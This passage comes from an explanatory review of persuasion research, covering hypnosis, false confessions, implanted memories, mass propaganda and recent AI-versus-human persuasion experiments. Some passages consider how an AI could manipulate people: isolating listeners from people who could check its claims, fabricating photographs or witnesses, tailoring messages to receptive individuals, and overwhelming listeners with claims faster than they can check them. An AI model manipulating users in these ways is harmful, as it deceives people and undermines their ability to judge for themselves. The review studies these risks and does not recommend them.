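The students who were pretending did everything the hypnotized ones did, so the experiment gives no reason to think that hypnosis caused the behaviour. Rowland had put strong pressure on the hypnotized people and almost none on the others, and the last two rows show how much difference pressure can make. The groups are tiny, but if even a few people will throw acid while wide awake, throwing it under hypnosis doesn't show that the hypnotist has taken control.

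Afterwards, almost all the students who had complied said they had felt safe. They assumed that responsible scientists wouldn't let anyone get hurt, and that the snake's venom had been removed or the assistant would duck. Precautions were in fact in place. When the experimenters made the same requests informally to university colleagues, all of them refused even to touch the coin. So the students complied because they trusted the experiment, not because they had stopped caring whether they blinded somebody.

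Orne and Evans say their experiment can't settle whether hypnosis can make someone commit a crime. They doubt that any laboratory experiment could, because people will assume that whatever a scientist asks them to do is safe. The hypnotized students did report feeling more passive and less worried about the consequences than when they were awake. But anyone who expects an AI to achieve a "hypnotic" level of persuasion can't cite ordinary hypnosis as a weaker version of it.

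Combining hypnosis with a drug may increase compliance a little. Bryant and Hung (2013), in *Oxytocin Enhances Social Persuasion during Hypnosis*, gave 28 easily hypnotized people either a placebo or oxytocin, a hormone that can increase trust. Those who got oxytocin were more likely to swear during the experiment and to dance on cue. Both acts are much milder than throwing acid, and a persuader limited to words can't administer hormones.

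### Confessions that suspects come to believe

Police interrogations provide some of the best evidence that a persuader can change what people believe about themselves. Gudjonsson (2021), in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, describes three kinds of false confession. Some people volunteer a confession without police pressure. Others know they are innocent but comply to escape the pressure. In the third kind, an internalized false confession, innocent suspects come to believe they committed the crime.

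Innocent suspects who come to believe they committed a crime usually start by losing confidence in their own memories, perhaps because they were drunk at the time or because the police insist that they have blocked it out. They accept that they could have done it, then that they probably did, and then try to work out how it must have happened. In the 1970s, the American teenager Peter Reilly came to doubt his memory in this way and confessed to killing his mother, though he was innocent.

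False confessions in general are not rare. They contributed to about 30% of the wrongful convictions that American courts later overturned. In a survey of 2,726 European school pupils whom the police had questioned, 13.8% said they had confessed to something they hadn't done. But these figures include all three kinds of false confession, and many of the pupils may have confessed just so they could go home.

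Interrogations that produce false confessions are often long. American police officers estimated that interrogations typically last about 1.5 to 4 hours, but those in a collection of proven false confessions averaged 16.3 hours. Questioning lasted much longer in an Icelandic case, in which the courts convicted six people in connection with the supposed deaths of two men who had disappeared separately in 1974. There were no bodies or forensic evidence. One of the six spent 741 days in solitary confinement and at least 340 hours under questioning. Another, Gudjón Skarphedinsson, came to believe he had been involved, although he never had any memory of it. In 2018, Iceland's Supreme Court overturned the convictions of the five men in the group.

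The authorities also led a prosecution witness in the same case to believe a false story when he was unsure of his memory. Ten months later, he realised that he hadn't seen what he had described and withdrew his statement. Now that he was sure, he refused to repeat the story even when they put him in solitary confinement.

Researchers disagree about how deep these changes go. The sociologists Richard Ofshe and Richard Leo argue that ordinary interrogation produces only a temporary, unstable change of belief, and they consider the word "internalized" misleading. Gudjonsson accepts that this is true of most cases. Suspects usually believe only that they may have committed the crime, or probably did, and most recover within hours of the confusion passing. But some false beliefs have lasted months or years, and Gudjonsson points out that the treatment of the Icelandic suspects was far from ordinary.

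### Implanted memories

Psychologists have produced similar effects without confining anyone. In a 1995 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people four stories about their childhoods. Three were true. The fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five, was false but included convincing details supplied by a relative. After two interviews, about a quarter of the participants seemed to remember the false event, at least in part.

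How often this works depends heavily on what counts as a memory. The first six rows of the table come from *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), a review of the experiments for expert witnesses. The last two come from *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016), which averaged the results of many such studies.

| False event | What counted as a memory | Share of participants |
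|---|---|---|
| Lost in a mall, original | Full or partial, as judged by researchers | 25% |
| Lost in a mall, 2023 repeat | Full or partial, as judged by researchers | 35% |
| The same | Participants said they remembered it | 14% |
| The same | Reanalysis by critics | Perhaps 4% |
| Committing a crime as a teenager | As first published | 70% |
| The same | Reanalysis with stricter definitions | 26–30% |
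| Various childhood events | Some feeling of remembering | 47% |
| Various childhood events | Full memory | 15% |

Andrews and Brewin, the critics who arrived at the 4% figure, reanalysed the transcripts of the 2023 experiment, which had 123 participants. They looked for six main details of the false story, such as crying and being rescued by an elderly woman. Participants who had a false memory according to the original researchers mentioned only about one and a half of these details on average. About half of these participants described something that might really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else.

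The experimenters replied that this test is unfair, since people also misremember many details of real events. One of the six details was the child's age, which nobody with a "full" false memory mentioned. Loftus and others added that people often build a false memory out of pieces of true ones, so a true detail doesn't make the whole memory true. They also cited experiments in which people came to remember impossible events.

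The critics have shown that 35% is probably too high an estimate of how many people vividly remember something that never happened. But real events that the family forgot can't easily explain every result. In one small study, researchers showed 20 people a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. By the third interview, half of them had at least a partial memory of the ride.

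Belief may matter more to a persuader than memory. In the 2023 experiment, another 52% of participants believed that they had been lost in the mall but couldn't remember it. A rational person could have made the same mistake, because the researchers attributed the story to a relative who had no obvious reason to lie. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that they once got lost in a shop, and that their mother would be twenty times as likely to tell the story if it were true as if it were false. By Bayes' rule, hearing the story from her should make them about 83% sure that it happened.

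The beliefs also seem fairly easy to undo. At the end of the 2023 experiment, the researchers explained over a video call that they had made the story up. They followed participants up in *Unringing the bell*, and the explanation had worked for the vast majority, according to Drouin and colleagues. Three participants still insisted after the explanation that they really had been lost, which may have been true.

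### A persuader who has only words

An AI that can only talk can't use confinement or sleep deprivation, which produced most of the compliance in the Chinese camps and Icelandic cells.

Captors with total control rarely changed anyone's deeper beliefs, but this doesn't show that an AI with a chat window would also fail. Captors are unusually bad at earning trust, because prisoners know what their captors want and have good reason to discount what they say. People choose to consult an AI, often about things that matter to them, and may come to trust it as the students trusted the scientists in Sydney. Captivity may make it easier to get prisoners to sign a statement but harder to change their beliefs. The interrogators were also human, so their failures don't establish an upper limit for all persuaders.

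The clearest changes of belief in this record came largely through talk. Interrogators told suspects that their memories were unreliable, and experimenters told participants that a false story had come from their mother. Neither needed exotic techniques, and an AI could do both, as well as invent a photograph or a witness in seconds. But the false beliefs were mostly about plausible events in the person's own past that they couldn't easily check. Persuading someone that they once got lost in a shop is very different from persuading them to give up their religion, and believing they got lost gives them no reason to do anything in particular.

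Isolation is probably the most important advantage that captors have and a chatbot lacks. A prisoner can't ring a friend to check the interrogator's story, whereas someone talking to an AI at home usually can. Many prisoners' false beliefs faded once they were free to talk to other people. A persuader with only words would therefore gain a lot by convincing listeners not to consult anyone else, or not to trust the people they would ask.

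## Demagogues and mass propaganda

The crowds who listen to demagogues mostly come by choice, and some go on to vote, march or even kill for the speaker's cause. People who think words alone can move millions often cite Adolf Hitler. After he gave an inflammatory speech in Munich in 1925, Bavaria banned him from speaking in public, many other German states did the same, and his party stagnated. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, Hitler began an enormous speaking campaign, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to more than 37% in July 1932.

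The rival explanation is that conditions in Germany changed. Between those two elections, the Depression put millions out of work and voters lost faith in the established parties. The Nazis also built a national organization, including a paramilitary force that attacked opponents, and in 1933 they gained control of the police and the radio. On this view, a demagogue mostly wins over people whom a crisis has already made receptive.

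Both explanations fit the rise in the Nazi vote. To separate them, researchers look for people who lived in similar conditions but were exposed to different amounts of propaganda.

### Hitler's speeches

Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, traced 455 public appearances that Hitler made between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. He favoured populous places and, from 1932, places near an airfield, so simply comparing the places he visited with those he didn't would be misleading. Selb and Munzert therefore matched areas within ten kilometres of an appearance with areas further away that he had been about equally likely to visit, judging by factors such as electorate size and earlier election results. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in the two groups from one election to the next.

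It changed by about the same amount in both groups. Most estimates were within one percentage point of zero, and hardly any were statistically significant. Places he visited several times did not differ systematically from places he visited once.

The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. The incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, limited the campaign to six days and made no appearances, while Hitler chartered a plane and made 21. Hitler's speeches gained him one or two percentage points where he spoke, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's inflammatory campaign speeches weren't the deciding factor in Nazi Party rise*, but he still lost by 53% to 37%. Perhaps the speeches worked better than usual because nobody was answering them, or because people voted before the effect wore off.

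The comparison would miss anything the speeches achieved equally across the country, such as making the party look energetic. A small effect on an area's vote can also hide a larger effect on the audience. In a county with 100,000 voters, one percentage point is 1,000 people, or one in fifteen of an average crowd of 15,000. Hitler may therefore have won over a few per cent of the people who heard him. Winning over half of them would have shown up in the results, unless most of the crowd were going to vote for him anyway.

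### Radio against the Nazis and for them

German radio was mostly apolitical until 1929, when the government added pro-government political news. It gave the Nazis and the Communists no airtime. After Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with better and worse access to radio before and after each change, and estimates how the Nazis would have done without radio.

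| Election | Political slant of radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Pro-government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Pro-Nazi | 43.9% | 41.0% |

These effects are large enough to matter in an election, but they don't explain the Nazis' rise. In 1930, the party's vote grew sevenfold despite anti-Nazi radio broadcasts. Five weeks of pro-Nazi broadcasts in 1933 produced only about a quarter of its gain since the previous November. During those weeks the Nazis also arrested Communist leaders, restricted the press and attacked Social Democrats' meetings, which presumably accounts for some of the rest.

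Adena and colleagues also studied radio's effects once the dictatorship was secure. They counted anti-Semitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and deportations of Jews, which at that stage often followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Radio increased both in places with a long history of anti-Semitism but reduced both elsewhere. The broadcasts seem to have put some listeners off, even though the Nazis had a monopoly of the airwaves.

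### Growing up under the Nazis

Propaganda seems to have had a more lasting effect on children. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used surveys of Germans' attitudes to Jews from 1996 and 2006. They counted someone as a committed anti-Semite if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 4% of all respondents met this standard, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s. The youngest of that group were six when the war ended and had lived for half a century since then without Nazi rule.

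The effect was stronger where prejudice was already common. In towns where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes before the First World War, being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed anti-Semite by about four percentage points. Where those parties had won 10% of the vote, the estimates imply a rise of about eight points.

The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town made no difference to the size of the effect. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that the most likely cause was indoctrination in schools and the Hitler Youth, which was much the same everywhere. But that uniformity means there was no comparison group of German children who escaped it, and growing up during the war may have affected these children in other ways. About nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not become committed anti-Semites by this measure, although their views were more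 hostile on average.

Nazi radio propaganda backfired in places with little history of anti-Semitism, whereas growing up under the Nazis increased anti-Semitism even there. The two studies measured different things, but their results may also differ because young children have few existing beliefs for propaganda to contradict. Children under the Nazis also had little chance to hear another view, because the regime ran their schools and youth groups and controlled the media. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of their age from the effect of the regime's control over what they heard.

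### Father Coughlin

The United States provides the best evidence that a demagogue can change many adults' behaviour without controlling the state. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had about 30 million weekly radio listeners in the 1930s. He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 he was calling the president a liar controlled by bankers and communists.

Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, calculated how strong Coughlin's radio signal was in each county. Hills block radio waves, so some counties had worse reception than otherwise similar ones for reasons unrelated to politics. A one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about 2.4 percentage points. In the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang puts Coughlin's persuasion rate at 28%, meaning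 that more than a quarter of the listeners who would otherwise have supported Roosevelt did not. The usual range for news media is 6% to 20%. Wang measured reception rather than listening, so the 28% also depends on an estimate of how many people tuned in.

Conditions helped Coughlin too. Wang points out that people wanted an explanation for the Depression and trusted him because he was a priest. His broadcasts had more effect among Catholics and less in counties with higher literacy. He was also criticising a president he had once supported, and a sensible listener would take his criticism more seriously than the same criticism from a lifelong opponent.

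Coughlin was much less successful at building something new. In 1936 he helped found a third party, whose presidential campaign "failed spectacularly" (Finn 2016, *Charles Coughlin*). Most of the votes Roosevelt lost because of him went to the Republicans, and Roosevelt won easily. Coughlin also depended on stations to sell him airtime. After broadcasters adopted a rule against discussing controversial subjects in sponsored programmes, almost none would sell it to him, and he went off the air in 1940. But his influence outlasted his broadcasts, and Roosevelt continued to do worse in the places where radio reception of them had been best.

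### Rwanda and public messages

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared violence in villages with better and worse reception, which varied because hills blocked the signal. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10% of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. The broadcasts also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

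Such broadcasts can affect what people do without changing anyone's opinion. The 2012 draft of *Propaganda and Conflict* presents a model in which radio can also help people act together. Suppose every tenant in a building would join a rent strike if at least half the others did, but nobody strikes because each expects the others to keep paying. If the tenants' association announces the strike over a loudspeaker, everyone knows that everyone else has heard, and the strike may begin even though nobody has changed their mind about the landlord. In Rwanda, people who were already willing to kill could similarly have learned from broadcasts that others would join them and that the authorities would not punish them.

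The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio was a major cause of the genocide. He interviewed about 200 convicted perpetrators, and most said that other people had recruited or pressured them face to face. Much of the killing also happened before the station's most explicit broadcasts. Other critics object that good reception in a village doesn't show that people there were listening.

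The objection about listening is serious, because few rural Rwandans had a radio. The interviews are easier to reconcile with the 10% estimate. If a man joined because of a neighbour who had heard the broadcasts, he would naturally mention the neighbour rather than the radio. Even if the estimate is right, about 90% of the violence would have happened without the station, since officials, soldiers and militias were organizing the killing.

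### Whether propaganda works only on people who already agree

Mercier argues that propaganda works mostly on people who are already inclined to agree. In his view, demagogues succeed by saying what part of the public wants to hear, and they usually fail when they try to persuade people of something else.

This claim could easily become impossible to test, because one can always say that people who were persuaded were already inclined to agree. The German studies avoid the problem by measuring the inclination long before the propaganda. Voigtländer and Voth used elections between 1890 and 1912, while Adena and colleagues used votes from 1924 and massacres of Jews during the Black Death, almost six centuries before the Nazis. Both found that propaganda worked best where earlier antisemitism was strongest, as Mercier would predict.

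But children in towns with no record of voting for anti-Semites also became more hostile. Coughlin is also a problem for Mercier, because many of the people he turned against Roosevelt would otherwise have voted for Roosevelt. They may already have been dissatisfied, but if that made them "inclined to agree" with Coughlin, the phrase includes people who were inclined to do the opposite of what he urged.

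Even if Mercier is right about opinions, propaganda can be dangerous. It can get people who already agree with it to act, by persuading them that acting is worth the effort, that others will join in or that nobody will punish them. In the petition experiments, too, AI mainly got existing supporters to sign.

### The demagogues nobody remembers

Famous demagogues are a biased sample, because we rarely hear about the ones who failed. Suppose that, of 1,000 equally gifted agitators, ten live through a crisis that suits their message. Half of those ten succeed, compared with one in a thousand of the others, so about six become famous. Someone who read only their biographies might conclude that brilliant speaking is enough to succeed, even though about 994 equally brilliant speakers failed.

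Hitler's career shows how much the same speaker's results can vary. In May 1928, his party won 2.6% of the vote. Bavaria had let him speak again more than a year earlier, but Prussia, the largest state, still banned him from speaking. The party won 18% in 1930, after the Depression had begun. Between July and November 1932, at the end of his busiest year of campaigning, its share fell from 37% to 33%, though he had presumably not become a worse speaker.

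But a crisis doesn't determine who benefits from it. In the first round of the 1932 presidential election, Hitler won 30% of the vote and the Communist leader Ernst Thälmann 13.5%, although both promised desperate voters a complete break with the existing system. Differences in skill may partly explain the gap, along with differences in their programmes and organizations. A gifted leader might achieve little in ordinary times and a great deal in a crisis. Selb and Munzert's results don't rule this out, because they measured what Hitler's visits added in particular places, not how the party would have done under another leader.

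### An AI without a party or a monopoly

If demagogues owe their success mainly to skill, a sufficiently skilled AI should be able to win a mass following in a calm and prosperous country, even for a cause that interests hardly anyone, but none of these cases is an example of that. If conditions matter more, an AI without an organization or control of the media would at best be in Coughlin's position. It might turn many people against a politician they already doubted, particularly during a crisis, but it would struggle to get a new party elected.

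An AI would have an advantage over Coughlin and the Nazis because it could talk to people individually. A radio station broadcasts the same message to everyone, so it gains support in one town and loses it in another. An AI could work out who is receptive, and say something different to the rest or leave them alone. If existing attitudes set the limit on propaganda, this would help the AI reach that limit with more people, but it wouldn't turn opponents into supporters.

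The German evidence on children suggests that the limit on persuasion may be higher for a persuader that reaches people young and faces little competition. An AI doesn't have that kind of monopoly if people can ignore it or check it against other sources, but it would come much closer if it taught a generation of children and supplied most of their news and entertainment.

Private conversations are also a poor way to coordinate people. A tenant whose chatbot recommends a rent strike doesn't know whether her neighbours' chatbots have recommended it too. The AI could tell her so, but she would have to trust it. If the call came over a loudspeaker, she would know that everyone had heard it. To get people to act together, the AI would probably need to address them publicly or put them in touch with one another, and it would then be building an organization.

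## AI against the best human persuaders

To compare human and AI persuaders, an experiment must give both the same task, similar listeners and the same amount of time. Before 2026, such experiments produced no clear winner. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found an average difference between language models and people of g = 0.02 in the models' favour, where g is d with a small correction for sample size. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, that is about half a point on a 100-point scale. The true average could plausibly lie between a human lead of 1.4 points and an AI lead of 2.8.

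That average describes few of the studies well, because chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between their results. It is also a poor guide to recent AI. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages. But the same analysis implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The analysis had only twelve results to explain, so it may have fitted noise.

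One of the seven studies was the quiz contest run by Liu and colleagues. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question. In the follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no clear lead. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, so the results don't show how AI would do against experts.

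### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 to test AI against stronger human persuaders. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, and the researchers registered their plans before collecting the data. The first three measured attitudes in the way described earlier, with GPT-4o chatting to the control group. Each policy statement included the policy's main drawback. For example, a higher state pension age would mean more people still doing demanding jobs in their late sixties. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on information. Nobody told listeners whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

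The weakest human opponents were 132 randomly chosen members of the British public, who earned £12 an hour, plus a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. To find talented persuaders, the team also held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and 9,475 conversations. It invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI, and 87 did.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue, and the other human persuaders had to argue the same ones. The debaters had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research and held about five practice conversations. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

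The best persuaders in every group except the random members of the public won prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging about £8 per conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
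| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Chance is very unlikely to explain any of these leads, since even the smallest has a plausible range of 2.5 to 5.7 points. The AI was ahead on all ten issues, and no individual human's estimated effect matched the AI's average. Listeners in the first two experiments dropped out slightly less often when talking to an AI, but the AI still leads under pessimistic assumptions about what those who left would have said.

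Canvassers who had held thousands of conversations did no better than the tournament winners. Much of a canvasser's skill presumably lies in tone of voice, timing and reading faces, which don't help in a chat window. Debaters also normally compete out loud, so both groups were expert persuaders who had gained most of their expertise by speaking. Only the tournament winners were chosen for their skill at persuading people in written chat.

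Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that the strongest AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found Claude models the most persuasive of seven leading models, in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models they tested beat standard campaign advertisements, which are much easier to beat than a champion debater.

### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides, by improving the humans and by handicapping the AI.

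For the first, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also go through their own old conversations, see how far each listener had moved, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Until then, nobody had told them how persuasive they were. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims that could be checked. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment each time, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table compares the uncoached debaters with the AI's average over three experiments.)

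Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies worked much better. In the original contest, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and were ready in under a second. The team then ran a version in which the AI's replies averaged about 51 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

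This makes it unlikely that the AI had discovered arguments far better than any the champions knew. If it had, it should have kept some of its lead when both sides wrote equally short messages. Still, the slowed-down AI tied with champions who had done about 16 hours of paid preparation. In practice, nobody using an AI to persuade people will make it wait a minute and a half before replying, so its speed remains an advantage, though a less mysterious one than many people expect from a superhuman persuader.

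Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text matters because it contains more factual claims. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The limits on length and speed cut the AI's claims from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven. Listeners also found the slower AI more human. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasiveness. After adjusting for claim density, the team found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

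Persuasion increases with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling goes with roughly the same gain. Judging by the two versions of the AI, that gain is about 2.6 points. A persuader already making 37 claims would therefore need 37 more for another 2.6 points.

Facts may not be the whole explanation. The 89% figure comes from a small number of group averages, and a close fit is easier to get with averages than with individual conversations. The handicap also changed length, speed and claims together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

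The coached debaters are a more specific problem for the theory. Their 54% increase was only 1.6 extra claims per conversation, from about three to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won comfortably. Perhaps the debaters chose facts more relevant to the person they were talking to, or were better at something that a count of facts doesn't measure. Long replies may also persuade partly because they look thorough.

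Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Claim density predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were accurate, and listeners barely noticed inaccuracy. This fits Costello and colleagues' finding that AI argued for conspiracy theories about as effectively as it argued against them.

This could happen because the claims come too fast to check. In a typical fourteen-minute conversation, 37 claims is more than two and a half a minute, and nobody can check facts at that rate while also reading and replying. A Bayesian listener who couldn't check the claims would ask how the persuader had chosen them, and would give little weight to a long list from someone obviously arguing one side. She would also ask how many of the claims rested on the same evidence, which a listener with correlation neglect would not do.

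### Raising money for charity

People can give a policy a higher rating without giving anything up. In the petition experiments, supplying information also changed attitudes the most but produced the fewest signatures, so the AI's strength in argument might not have helped it get people to act. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had AI and canvassers compete to raise real money for Save the Children.

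The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a typed conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4p and Claude by 17.2p. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more on average. The team describes the AI as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 12.8p. The 10.8p difference between the two is more certain, with a plausible range of 6.4p to 15.1p.

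Listeners also rated Claude above the canvassers on seven ways of encouraging a donation, such as helping people plan how they would give and making them expect to regret not giving. Claude's instructions covered only one of the seven. Claude may have been better at all seven, but people who enjoyed a conversation, or who just gave money because of it, may rate everything about it highly.

Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not be much like real decisions about donating. The canvassing team's previous donors gave an average of £36.50 each, presumably out of their own pockets, whereas the listeners in the experiment were dividing up a small bonus from the researchers. The canvassers also didn't have to get a stranger to stop and listen, which is a large part of their usual job. Claude was clearly better at encouraging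 small acts of generosity in a chat window, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would raise more money than a canvasser on a doorstep.

### Willing strangers in a chat window

The contests establish that AI is more persuasive than expert humans in typed conversation with strangers who have agreed to take part. This meets the definition of superhuman persuasion at a stated task used so far, though the "best humans" were the best the researchers could recruit. The result may not hold if the conversation is spoken, the two parties know each other, or the listener has not agreed to take part.

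Some of the chat window's rules handicapped the humans. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their listener had replied. A debater who had spent eight hours on research had to type out every fact from scratch. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers. The handicap matters because speed and volume seem to have decided the contest. A campaign worker who could paste from a good file of prepared paragraphs might close part of the gap.

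Speech could narrow the AI's lead further. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people comfortably talk at around 150, and an AI can't talk much faster than that if listeners are to follow it. If the AI won mainly by delivering more words, most of its lead should vanish in a spoken conversation. Meeting in person might help humans further, since they can build rapport and show that they care. Hackenburg and colleagues list voice, video and face-to-face contact as open questions, but they cite evidence that rapport may add less than expected. In earlier experiments, political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled, non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive.

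The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and the team warns that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. This exception could be large. A woman deciding whether to have an operation may give more weight to one sentence from her sister, a nurse, than to 37 facts from a stranger, and she may be right to if her sister has been right before. But an AI that someone has consulted every day for a year is not a stranger either, so AI could eventually benefit from the same kind of trust.

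The listener's agreement to take part is the condition that fails most often outside the laboratory. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for such conversations probably don't hold their views very strongly. One American campaign that used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterm elections reported that only 1.7% replied. If those who replied shifted as much as the participants in the experiments, about 13 points, and nobody else shifted, the average effect on everyone texted would be about 0.2 points.

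Tadepalli also notes that only 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That doesn't seem disappointing, since an hour is more than four times as long as a typical conversation in the experiments. The chatbots' main problem was getting a first reply.

Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. But these advertisements don't show how persuasive an AI is in conversation, and election results can differ from polls for many other reasons.

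Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, agrees that attention is the bottleneck and that persuading people is the "easy" part. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs a campaign $48 to $75 per voter won over, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful saving of a quarter to a half, but an AI conversation itself costs almost nothing, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes on finding people willing to have one.

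## Whether measured persuasion is levelling off

AI's lead over expert humans doesn't show how much more persuasive it could become, because even the best persuader in the world could be close to the limit. If AI is approaching a limit, the gains from better models and methods should be shrinking, and there is now enough data to look for this.

### Larger models and single messages

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 language models write arguments of about 200 words on ten American political issues, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. The smallest model had 70 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and the largest probably had more than 300 billion. Nearly 26,000 Americans then each rated their support for one of the policies, most after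 reading a message about it.

A message from a model of average size moved people by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of size, so each doubling of the number of parameters added a little under one point. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were then among the best available. No model's messages were clearly more persuasive than those written by people.

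A logarithm never stops rising, so this pattern alone doesn't imply a ceiling. The argument for a ceiling depends on why the larger models did better. The researchers checked whether each message was legible, on topic and on the right side. Small models often failed at least one check, while the best models always passed all three. After adjusting for the number of checks passed, the researchers found no clear effect of model size. An earlier version of the study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), puts the ceiling for such messages at about 12 points. According to Bocconi, the Italian university where one of the researchers works, the best-fitting curve implies that a model ten times larger than the largest one tested would gain less than one point.

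The score is crude, since a dull school essay and a brilliant speech would both get full marks. Models of very different ability had about the same effect, which is stronger evidence of levelling off. But they all had only 200 words, and nobody had trained them to persuade. The result may reflect a limit on what any persuader can do in 200 words.

### What makes conversations more persuasive

A larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the format was part of the limit. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British participants. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for a 200-word message it wrote. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) had found that interacting with an AI was not much more persuasive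 than reading one generic message, but its experiment was much smaller.

The levers study also measured how much various changes added to the effect of a conversation:

| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training (estimate) | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
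| The same, commercial models | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Personalization | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

The newer GPT-4o gained more than the 3.2 points the study would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. So even if larger models bring diminishing returns, developers can still make AI more persuasive by changing how they train a model of a given size.

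The researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict which draft reply would change the listener's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. According to the preprint, this raised the persuasive effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The method helped commercial models much less. This may reflect a ceiling, since those models were already more persuasive, but the researchers suggest instead that the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

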